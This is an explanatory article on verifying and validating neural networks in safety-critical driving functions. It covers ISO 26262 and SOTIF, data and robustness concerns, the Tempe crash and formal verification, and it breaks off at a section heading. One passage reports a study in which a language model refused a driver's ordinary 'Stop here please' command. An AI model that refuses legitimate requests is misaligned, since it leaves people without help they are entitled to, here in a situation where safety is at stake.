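# Verification and Validation of Deep Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Driving Functions, and the Case for Field Monitoring

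## What is checked when a car's driving function is verified and validated?

Safety engineers verify and validate a system before its release. Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that those requirements, and the finished system, are adequate for safety in real use. Both are long-established practice for brake and steering software, but they became harder when manufacturers began to use deep neural networks (DNNs), which are functions with many layers of weights learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Cars use DNNs to recognise road users, lanes and signs, and increasingly to plan the drive itself.

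### From a camera image to the brakes

As a car approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the road, a camera behind the windscreen records an image as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. An object-detection network turns the grid into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Sensor fusion combines this list with measurements from other sensors, such as radar, which measures distance and speed more directly than a camera does. Tracking links detections from successive moments, so that the software records one pedestrian with a path and a speed, rather than a new pedestrian in every image. Prediction then estimates where the pedestrian may go next, planning selects a manoeuvre, and control turns it into brake pressure and steering angle.

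Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a small function of this kind in full in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency brake for pedestrians on country roads, and it exists only in a simulator. It has no central fusion. The radar detects and tracks objects, and the network must analyse the camera image where the radar has found something once the time to collision falls below four seconds. For an object straight ahead, that time is the distance divided by the closing speed, so a car at 70 km/h is about three seconds from a person standing 60 metres away. The detector divides the image into cells and predicts boxes with confidence scores for each cell, and the software discards duplicate boxes. A separate check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If a pedestrian on a collision course remains after these steps, the car brakes at full power. The network must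 process at least ten images a second, and at that minimum rate a car at 70 km/h travels almost two metres between images.

### How the network gets its weights

The weights come from offline training, which ends before release. Developers collect images and attach the correct answer to each, for example a box around every pedestrian. The training program runs the network on these examples, measures the error of each output with a loss function, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over many repetitions it tries to make the average loss small:

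(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_w is the network with weights w, xᵢ is one of the n images, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the loss. Developers then freeze the weights, and the manufacturer installs them in every car. Until the next update, if the network fails to detect a pedestrian in a certain image, it will fail every time it is given that image, in any car in the fleet.

The average in the formula rests on two assumptions that matter for safety. The first is that images on the road will come from the same distribution as the training images. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, note that real applications often violate this assumption, and that a change in weather or camera set-up is enough to do so. Engineers call such a difference distribution shift. More data would help, but labelled data is costly and slow to obtain. The second assumption is that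 all errors matter equally. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that standard loss functions give every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers weight an error by the harm it could do. Unless developers correct for this, missing a child just in front of the car may count no more than missing a parked car far away.

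Developers hold back some of their data from training. They use one part, the "validation set", to compare versions of the network, and another, the "test set", for the final measurement. In machine learning, "validation" therefore means checking performance on held-out data. Safety engineers use the word much more broadly, so a network can do very well on its validation set even if no one has validated the car in that broader sense.

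### Driver assistance and driverless cars

A function is safety-critical if an error in it can injure someone. Emergency braking and the driving function of a driverless taxi are both examples, but they differ in who must catch the error.

Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), drivers using driver assistance remain responsible for the car and must watch the road and the system throughout, even while the system steers and brakes continuously. Only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an ADS as hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within set conditions. That task includes steering, braking, monitoring the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

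Engineers rate a hazard differently when a driver is present. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. If the network misses a pedestrian, severity is very high, but controllability is also very high because the driver can still brake. If the car brakes for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the network has classified as a person, the driver has no chance to counteract it. Without a driver, the high controllability rating for the missed pedestrian no longer holds, because nobody is there to brake. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore call it potentially problematic to rate controllability at all for a vehicle without a crew. Even when present, a driver is a weaker safeguard than the rating suggests. UNECE warns that people supervise less as a system gets better, and that driver-monitoring equipment can detect physical signs of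 disengagement but not a wandering mind.

### Requirements, and whether they are the right ones

One of SMIRK's requirements allows the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Another requires that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the network miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. Verifying these requirements consists only of running the network on images that had no influence on its training and counting the misses.

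Even if the counts meet the requirements, validation must still establish whether 7% is low enough, whether four seconds leave time to stop, and whether the test images included people in wheelchairs. Borg and colleagues settled the second question by calculating braking distances at different speeds, which confirmed the four-second threshold. They also cite a survey by Schwalbe and Schels that describes validation as the search for missing requirements and missing test cases. Validation is harder than verification largely because this search has no natural end.

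Both checks apply only within the operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions that engineers designed the system to handle. SMIRK's ODD covers only a narrow selection of rural roads. In principle, an ODD makes the amount of checking finite, but somebody has to keep the vehicle within it. Koopman and Widen compare this with aviation, where a pilot is supposed to avoid flying in extreme weather. A driverless car has to detect such limits itself and respond safely when conditions change without warning mid-journey.

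Manufacturers combine the results in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system's remaining risk is acceptable. Even for SMIRK's minimal ODD, the safety case for the network alone rests on 34 items of evidence. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that these regulations build on a safety case.

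Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The risk left after all safety measures is the residual risk, and no one expects it to be zero. Standards and regulations differ on how much is acceptable. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. The European Commission, in the 2022 text of its regulation, calls a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves the definition of "safe" to the safety case but considers the vehicle's total risk. Koopman and Widen observe that in practice the car industry judges each hazard separately, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks. They also doubt that "safer than a human driver" can serve as the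 only criterion, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to establish.

### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in hardware or software. A broken camera cable is a fault, and so is a programming error that makes the brake software crash. The standard is based on the implicit assumption that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

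A DNN can output a wrong answer even when the camera works and the computer executes every instruction correctly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such failures. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by the limits of a system that has no fault. European law contains the same idea under the name "operational safety", and its examples include missed detections, fog and low sunlight.

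ISO 21448 describes how such limits lead to danger as a chain of cause and effect. The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness already present in the system. The weakness may be in the specification, as when engineers specify too short a detection range, or in performance, as when the detector misses too many obstacles. A circumstance in the scene, called a triggering condition, activates the weakness and leads to a wrong output, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

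Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a road sign. Suppose a car meets a stop sign whose design was absent from the training data. The sign is the triggering condition. The functional insufficiency is the network's inability to generalise to such signs, and the wrong output is an object list without the stop sign. The hazardous behaviour is that the car drives on into the junction. Even then, harm depends on whether someone is crossing and whether they can get out of the way.

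A classification error can also be harmless because it doesn't change what the car does. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, the car still stops. A count of classification errors would treat this mistake the same as one that makes the car fail to stop, which is one reason why a network's accuracy is a poor measure of a car's safety.

A weakness can stay hidden for a long time if nothing triggers it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. It works as intended until a slower vehicle is ahead on a curved road, and then it detects that vehicle late. Hazardous behaviour can also be a failure to react. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the car does not adjust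 its distance to a truck ahead that has plates of ice on it.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that the standard's chain lacks a concept of errors over time. If the detector misses an obstacle in a single image, the car can make up for the lost moment by braking harder. If the detector keeps missing it, the car eventually can no longer stop in time. SMIRK's requirement on runs of five images reflects the same concern. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that checking outputs gets harder as networks take over more of the driving. Engineers can compare a perception output with a true answer, such as whether a pedestrian was there, but prediction and planning have no such answer. There, they can only judge whether a forecast covered the plausible futures or how far a plan departed from the desired policy.

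### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known to the developers and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A pedestrian in low sun may be a known hazardous scenario, which engineers can write a requirement for and test. A stop sign of unfamiliar design is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody comes across it. Many unknown scenarios are harmless because the system happens to cope with them.

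In the SOTIF process, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, engineers verify the system against known hazardous scenarios. During validation, they explore whether unknown ones exist and estimate how likely the car is to meet them. Once they discover a scenario, they can change the system to handle it and verify the change. They release the vehicle when they judge the residual risk small enough.

That judgement concerns things nobody has yet seen, and new ones keep appearing. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and many data sets lack. A network trained on such data would generally classify the riders as pedestrians, although they move much faster. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 21448 is nevertheless based on the assumption that developers can complete their specifications well enough before deployment. However, the standard also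 requires manufacturers to keep checking their risk estimate once the vehicles are in use.

The term "monitoring" refers to two different activities. A runtime monitor is a component in the vehicle that checks, during driving, whether the network's current output can be trusted. In field monitoring, the manufacturer or a regulator collects and analyses data from vehicles in service to find risks and correct them across the fleet.

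## Why do conventional safety methods fail on a trained neural network?

Carmakers have long based software safety on how people write and check code. ISO 26262 requires developers to follow a process whose rigour matches the risk, rather than measure how often their software fails, on the assumption that such a process leaves few enough errors in the code. This assumption fails for a DNN because nobody writes the rules it uses to recognise a pedestrian, so developers cannot check them in the usual way.

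### What ISO 26262 requires of software

Engineers first list the hazards of a function and rate each one by severity, controllability and how often the situation arises. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal, which they refine into requirements for the system, then the software, then each software unit. They verify each more detailed version against the one before it. An assessor can therefore trace a piece of code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

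Part 6 of the standard covers software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in the 2011 edition, including coding guidelines, inspections and several kinds of test. How strongly the standard recommends a method depends on the ASIL.

Developers must also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. Full statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once, and full branch coverage means that every branch has been taken. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. It requires every condition in a decision to be both true and false at least once, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself (Sun, Huang and Kroening, *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). According to *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), ISO 26262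 requires statement coverage at ASIL A and MC/DC at ASIL D.

### A braking rule and a network

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that applies the emergency brake if the camera has detected a pedestrian on a collision course and the time to collision is below four seconds. A colleague can compare the code with the requirement word by word. If the programmer has typed 0.4 instead of 4, the colleague can see the mistake without running the code.

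A single test in which all three conditions are true runs every statement of the rule. MC/DC takes four tests:

| Test | Pedestrian detected | On collision course | Below four seconds | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |

Tests 2 to 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each time the decision changes. If the programmer had typed "or" in place of one of the "ands", at least one of these tests would fail.

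The detection itself comes from a network. The network's program code is short and consists mainly of multiplications and additions, which a reviewer can check easily. What the network has learned lies in its weights, and a large network may have hundreds of millions of them, as Borg, Englund and colleagues point out in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018). A typical neuron, the basic unit of a network, computes

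max(0, w·x + b)

where x holds the outputs of the previous layer, w the neuron's weights and b a constant. The neuron is active if the result is above zero. Nothing in the formula refers to pedestrians, so a reviewer cannot trace the neuron to a requirement, and no weight is wrong in the obvious way that 0.4 is wrong.

Code coverage doesn't help either, because a single image runs practically every statement. Researchers therefore tried neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two test images were enough to reach 100% on LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, because most images activate its neurons anyway. At least eight of the ten digits were therefore never tested. Full neuron coverage of a pedestrian detector would likewise be no evidence that the tests included a child,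 a wheelchair user or a dark road.

MC/DC does not transfer well to neural networks. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes full MC/DC coverage as either trivial or intractable, depending on the formula inside the neurons. If the formula is a smooth curve (tanh), the code has no branches, and any test covers it. With the formula above, every neuron is a branching point, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. The paper's more basic objection is that developers cannot decide in advance what a neuron will stand for, whereas the conditions in a hand-written program divide the inputs into meaningful situations, such as "below four seconds". Coverage measures designed for DNNs have not clearly solved this problem. In a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*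 (2020), test sets with more error-provoking images tended to score lower on an MC/DC-style measure.

The problem starts with the requirements, before any testing. A threshold such as four seconds can be specified completely, but nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki note that people themselves seem to learn such categories partly from examples. They also argue that a training set can't serve as the specification, because a specification covers every possible input, while a training set covers only its own images and may not even be representative. Engineers can write partial rules, such as that adding snow to a scene must not change who counts as a pedestrian, but these leave most of the function unspecified.

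When hand-written software fails a test, developers can correct the error, and ISO 26262 requires them to examine every such failure at every ASIL. But neural networks normally fail some of their tests and can still meet their requirements. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, meets its requirement even if it misses 7% of nearby pedestrians.

### The first systematic analyses

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found that machine learning affects the standard in five areas: hazard identification, the types of fault, the use of training sets, the level of the system at which developers use learning, and the required software techniques. About 40% of the standard's techniques for individual software units did not apply to a learned component.

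In their longer report of 2018, Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain usable if one of two things were missing, either a specification or an implementation that people can interpret. For each ASIL they computed

S = Σ C(m)·R(m) / Σ R(m)

where R(m) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, and C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. They then averaged the scores over the four ASILs. Without a specification, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remained. With a specification but no way to interpret the implementation, 97% of testing remained, but only 26% of verification. A pedestrian detector lacks both, so its scores can be no higher than 26% for verification and 52% for testing. These figures depend on the judgement of two researchers about each method, and ISO has since issued a second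 edition of the standard.

In Sweden, Borg and colleagues held six workshops with engineers from companies including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, reviewed 64 papers, and surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017. The workshops produced mostly open questions. Participants could not say what complete test coverage means for a DNN, or whether ISO 26262 should treat a DNN as a single software unit. They also asked whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, for which the standard sets target rates. Both occur at some low rate, but hardware fails at random, whereas a frozen network repeats its error whenever it receives the same image.

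Of the 49 practitioners, 29 agreed that their organisations found verification and validation of learned functions particularly difficult, and only 10 believed their organisations were well prepared. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts. None of the solutions proposed in the 64 papers addressed how to specify requirements, and this gap is more telling than the practitioners' answers. Borg and colleagues concluded that new standards, rather than amendments to ISO 26262, would probably have to bridge the gap. In 2024, ISO published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

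### Concerns about the open world and the data

Early analyses showed which methods fail, but engineers also need to know what makes a network go wrong. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list fourteen "safety concerns", by which they mean sources of a functional insufficiency in a DNN. They sort these into four groups, which cover the open world, the data, the network, and its evaluation. They catalogue sources rather than wrong outputs because the same wrong output can have different causes that need different remedies. For example, a network may miss a stop sign because the sign's design is new or because someone has put a misleading sticker on it.

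The first open-world problem is that engineers cannot fully specify what the network will see. They can describe a junction by its lanes, lights, weather and road users, but they cannot specify it pixel by pixel. Even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Developers therefore specify scenes roughly and rely on varied real recordings to supply the detail.

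Recordings never cover everything. Some events are so rare that developers collect few or no examples, yet so severe that they add as much to the total risk as common, milder ones. Conditions also change after the recordings end. Abrecht and colleagues mention seasons, fashion, new technology and the ageing of the car's sensors, any of which can cause distribution shift. Manufacturers can look for this shift across a fleet in service.

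The data group covers mistakes developers make when preparing collected data. A camera that records ten images a second produces long runs of nearly identical pictures. If developers divide these at random between training and test sets, the test set contains near-copies of training images and the score is too high, a problem called data leakage. Keeping each city entirely in one set, as the Cityscapes data set does, reduces the problem. But information can leak even from a secret test set if developers repeatedly test new versions on it and use the results to choose among them.

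Wrong labels teach the network errors during training, and during testing they can make a correct answer count as wrong or a wrong one as correct. Bias is harder to notice because the labels may all be right. Most streets have fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians, so most recordings do too. Developers can add images of wheelchair users, but this may unexpectedly change the network's performance on other groups. The data may also come from the wrong source, such as a different type of camera, another region or a simulator. If the test data have the same defect, the test will not reveal it.

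### Concerns about the network and its evaluation

Abrecht and colleagues call the opacity of a network "incomprehensibility". A network learns its own features during training, and these seldom match anything a person would look for. Engineers who find an error therefore often cannot explain it, and without an explanation they cannot argue that they have removed its cause. They evaluate the network mostly by running statistical tests on it as a black box.

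Networks are also brittle, so a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output even when the meaning of the scene stays the same. In one published example, a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey. Changes in light, weather or sensor noise can have similar effects. The output can also vary between video frames in which a pedestrian hardly moves. The detector may find the person in one frame, miss them in another and report very different confidence in a third. The tracker then has to determine whether the person has disappeared or the detector has made a mistake.

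Confidence scores are a weak guide to that decision. They are well calibrated if, for example, nine out of ten detections with 90% confidence are correct. Those of DNNs usually are not, and although developers can correct them, the correction becomes less reliable on images unlike the training data. A common formula for turning the network's raw scores z into confidences is the softmax function:

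pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax confidences always add up to 100% across the classes the developers chose. Suppose a network with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian receives an image of a mattress on the road and computes raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these scores into a 98% confidence in "car". That figure only compares "car" with the other two classes, because softmax assigns no probability to the object being none of the three.

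A network's design choices can also conflict. Developers can train a network on deliberately manipulated images to make it less brittle, but it may then perform worse on ordinary images.

The central difficulty in the evaluation group is underspecification. Many different networks fit the same training data equally well, and the data do not determine which of them training will produce. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 50 of 1,000 people in a test. One misses people in all kinds of scenes, while most of the people the other misses are partly hidden by parked cars. The second detector is much more dangerous in a narrow street, despite its identical score. Developers can discover this only if they think to test the detectors separately on partly hidden people. For the same reason, a retrained version with an equally good score may miss different people, so the old version's test results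 do not show that the new one is safe.

Average test scores share a weakness with standard loss functions. They count every miss equally unless developers weight errors or test the detection of nearby people separately.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had computed and reported its findings in 2019.

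The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian. At each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated a person steadily crossing the road as an object with no history of movement. The system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a one-second delay, which Uber had added to prevent needless braking, then held back the response. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

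The changing labels resemble the instability that Abrecht and colleagues describe, but the NTSB did not establish that a weakness in a neural network caused them. The rest of the sequence can be explained without a DNN. People had decided to discard the tracking history and delay the braking, and Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which is an insufficiency in the specification. Conventional review could have found each of these decisions because they were explicit, but it could not have predicted when the labels would change.

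### How much of the problem comes from the road?

Uber's failure to plan for people crossing mid-block would have been just as dangerous in a car without machine learning. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), written by a team from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, argues more generally that researchers and standards separate "AI" problems too strictly from others. Whatever kind of software they use, ADS developers have to define safe behaviour for situations they cannot all foresee.

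Nolte and colleagues give the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between them. If the specification does not mention hidden areas, the car may drive too fast to stop in time. Engineers can identify this hazard, set a safety goal and require a suitable speed before anyone has chosen between a neural network and hand-written code. A requirement specific to AI, such as that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas, follows only after that choice. Nolte and colleagues accept that opacity, sensitivity to small input changes and the adequacy of data sets are problems specific to AI.

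The argument is convincing for the open-world concerns. A hand-written detector would have had no rule for electric scooters either, but a reviewer could have found the omission by searching the code. The developers of a neural network can only look for such a gap by testing the network on scooters.

Of the concerns on the Bosch list, Abrecht and colleagues regard the open-world and evaluation groups as relevant to any component of an automated car, and the data and network groups as specific to deep learning. By this rough count, eight of the fourteen concerns come with the DNN. Salay and Czarnecki's calculation also separates the effects of the open road from those of the network. The lack of a specification, largely due to the open road, removes about half of both verification and testing. Opacity, due to the network, removes about three quarters of verification but hardly any testing.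 Nolte and colleagues are therefore right about much of the difficulty of validation, but their argument does not explain the loss of code review. Developers also cannot easily return to hand-written perception, since they adopted learning partly because perception is so hard to specify.

### One network in place of many modules

In the designs discussed so far, the network supplies a list of objects and other software decides when to brake. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a steering angle or a planned path. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki advised against this design in 2017 because ISO 26262 assumes a system of separate components that engineers can specify and test one at a time.

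If an end-to-end network outputs no detections, engineers cannot verify that it misses at most 7% of pedestrians. Developers can add an output that lists pedestrians, but a correct list does not prove that the network used it to choose the path. The braking rule also no longer exists as readable code, so engineers lose the four tests that covered it. Failures are also harder to explain. In Tempe, investigators could distinguish the changing labels from the discarded history and the one-second delay because the software handled them in separate steps. An end-to-end network might have left them only a record of images and a late braking command.

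The behaviour-based analysis that Nolte and colleagues recommend still works here, because a safety goal such as preventing collisions with pedestrians applies to the whole car. Engineers can use the analysis to decide what to test for, but it does not restore the intermediate results they would need to check why the car behaved as it did.

Language models, which are large networks trained mainly on text, add further problems, including delay. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech and uses a language model to select a driving command. They spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 36 metres. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7 seconds,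 or about 71 metres. The longest delay with Gemini 3 Flash Preview was 105 seconds, or about two kilometres.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the other three models selected the stop command. In another run, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech recogniser passed on an empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left lane.

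Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and Feakins and colleagues claim only that they can occur. Smaller or faster models may reduce the delays. Feakins and colleagues trace the refusal to stop to how the developer trained the model to decline requests, which is harder to deal with by conventional means than a perception error or a fault in the car's own code. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model does not control its training or training data, so it cannot trace the behaviour through its own development process. The carmaker can add written instructions on how the model should behave, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes such a specification of values among its measures, but Feakins and colleagues consider this untested in safety-critical use.

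## What can be proved mathematically about a driving network?

A test on one image shows only what a network does with that image. But once developers freeze the weights, the network is a fixed formula, so computer scientists can try to prove a statement about infinitely many inputs at once, an approach called formal verification. Such proofs could partly make up for engineers no longer being able to check the software by reading it.

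### Local robustness

Because nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian, most proofs start from an image whose correct answer engineers already know. They choose such an input x, a distance ε and a set S of safe outputs, and try to prove local robustness:

f(x′) ∈ S for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here f is the network and xᵢ is one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel in one colour. If x shows a pedestrian, S could be the set of outputs in which "pedestrian" has the highest score. The inputs x′ form a box around x, in which each value can differ from its value in x by up to ε, independently of the others.

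A verification program can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input within the specified bounds that leads to an unsafe output), or no answer if it runs out of time.

### A proof for two neurons

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the outcome is safe if y is above zero. At x = (1, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.2 and y is 0.6, so the outcome is safe.

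The simplest method computes an interval for each neuron. For ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4, so y lies between 0.2 and 1.0, which proves safety. The exact range of y is only 0.4 to 0.8. The computed interval is wider because the method combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. These cannot occur together, since h₁ is smallest at x₁ = 0.9 and h₂ is largest at x₁ = 1.1.

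For ε = 0.2, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. The lower bound on y falls to −0.2, so it does not prove that y stays positive, although the exact minimum is 0.2.

Splitting on h₂ recovers the proof. If the second neuron is inactive, h₂ is zero and y equals h₁, which is at least 0.4. If it is active, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. The first neuron is active throughout the box, so

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂

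Since x₂ is at most 0.4, y is at least 0.2. These are the only two cases, and both are safe. In the active case, the program has to keep the formula, in which x₁ cancels out, because only recomputing the intervals would give −0.2 again.

### Exact methods

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Their program is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Engineers enter the network, the box and the opposite of what they hope to prove, in this case y ≤ 0. If no values satisfy all the conditions, the network is safe within the box.

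The solver builds on simplex, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It first allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these inconsistencies step by step. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many neurons never need splitting. This saves much work, since each split can double the number of cases.

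Mixed-integer solvers represent the two cases with a variable a, which can only be 0 or 1. In the example with ε = 0.2, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and four inequalities describe h₂ exactly:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 0.6a, h₂ ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a)

They force h₂ to be zero when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. The solver then looks for the smallest possible y. Both kinds of solver find the right answer given enough time, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

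### Bound propagation

Faster programs first settle for an approximation. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines and carry the resulting linear formulas through the network. In the example with ε = 0.2, the line 0.75z + 0.15 lies on or above the ReLU over the whole range of z. If it replaces h₂, then

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − (0.75z + 0.15) = 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.6

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, where it is 0.1. This proves safety without a split, because the formula remembers that both neurons depend on the same inputs. For larger boxes the approximation becomes too loose:

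| ε | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from lines | Exact minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.35 | −0.8 | −0.35 | −0.1 |

At ε = 0.25 the program must split h₂. This combination of bounds and splits is called branch and bound. The program discards every case whose lower bound is above zero and splits another neuron in each remaining case, until it has discarded them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. At ε = 0.35 no proof is possible, because the input (1, 0.55) gives y = −0.1.

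The α,β-CROWN program uses this method and tunes the numbers α and β to raise the lower bound. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU, and the program searches for the best slope. After a split, β lets the program use the known sign of z in each case. When h₂ is inactive, z is at most zero, so y is at least (x₁ − x₂) + βz for any nonnegative β. For ε = 0.2, β = 0 gives the bound 0.4, and β = 1 gives 0.6, the exact minimum for that case. Graphics processors can do these calculations for many cases at once.

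### How far the programs have come

Researchers compare their verification programs every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and properties became larger and more complex each year from 2020 to 2022. In the latest results, published in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Each problem had its own time limit, and the rules capped the total for a benchmark (a set of related problems) at six hours.

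The 94% covers only benchmarks that participants proposed and voted to count, so it can't be read as a success rate for neural networks in general. Progress is easier to see on the networks that Katz and colleagues used in 2017, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions and have 300 neurons and five inputs each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 of these problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

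For three traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties and proved none, even though the best of these networks recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. A high test score can therefore coexist with very little provable robustness. The properties involve only nine images, and some allow quite large pixel changes, so these results don't show how often such a network fails on the road.

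A small object detector, similar in design to SMIRK's, did much better, with 66 of 72 properties proved. Its developers had trained it on manipulated images, which makes proofs easier. Each property requires at least one bounding box to keep identifying the object with enough confidence. Additional bounding boxes are allowed, so a proof rules out missing a pedestrian within the pixel box but not braking for an object that isn't there.

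On 50 properties of a cruise-control network, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other programs each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property was therefore reported as both proved and violated. Rounding is the likely reason, since the rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the unsafe range by up to 0.0001. Carmakers face a similar problem if the chip in the car rounds more coarsely than the computer that produced the proof.

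Verification programs can also be wrong. The judges recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, while another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. It is unclear from the results whether the additional proofs are correct, because the benchmark's developers had removed most problems with counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. A safety case that relies on formal verification would need a similar check.

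### Competition networks and car networks

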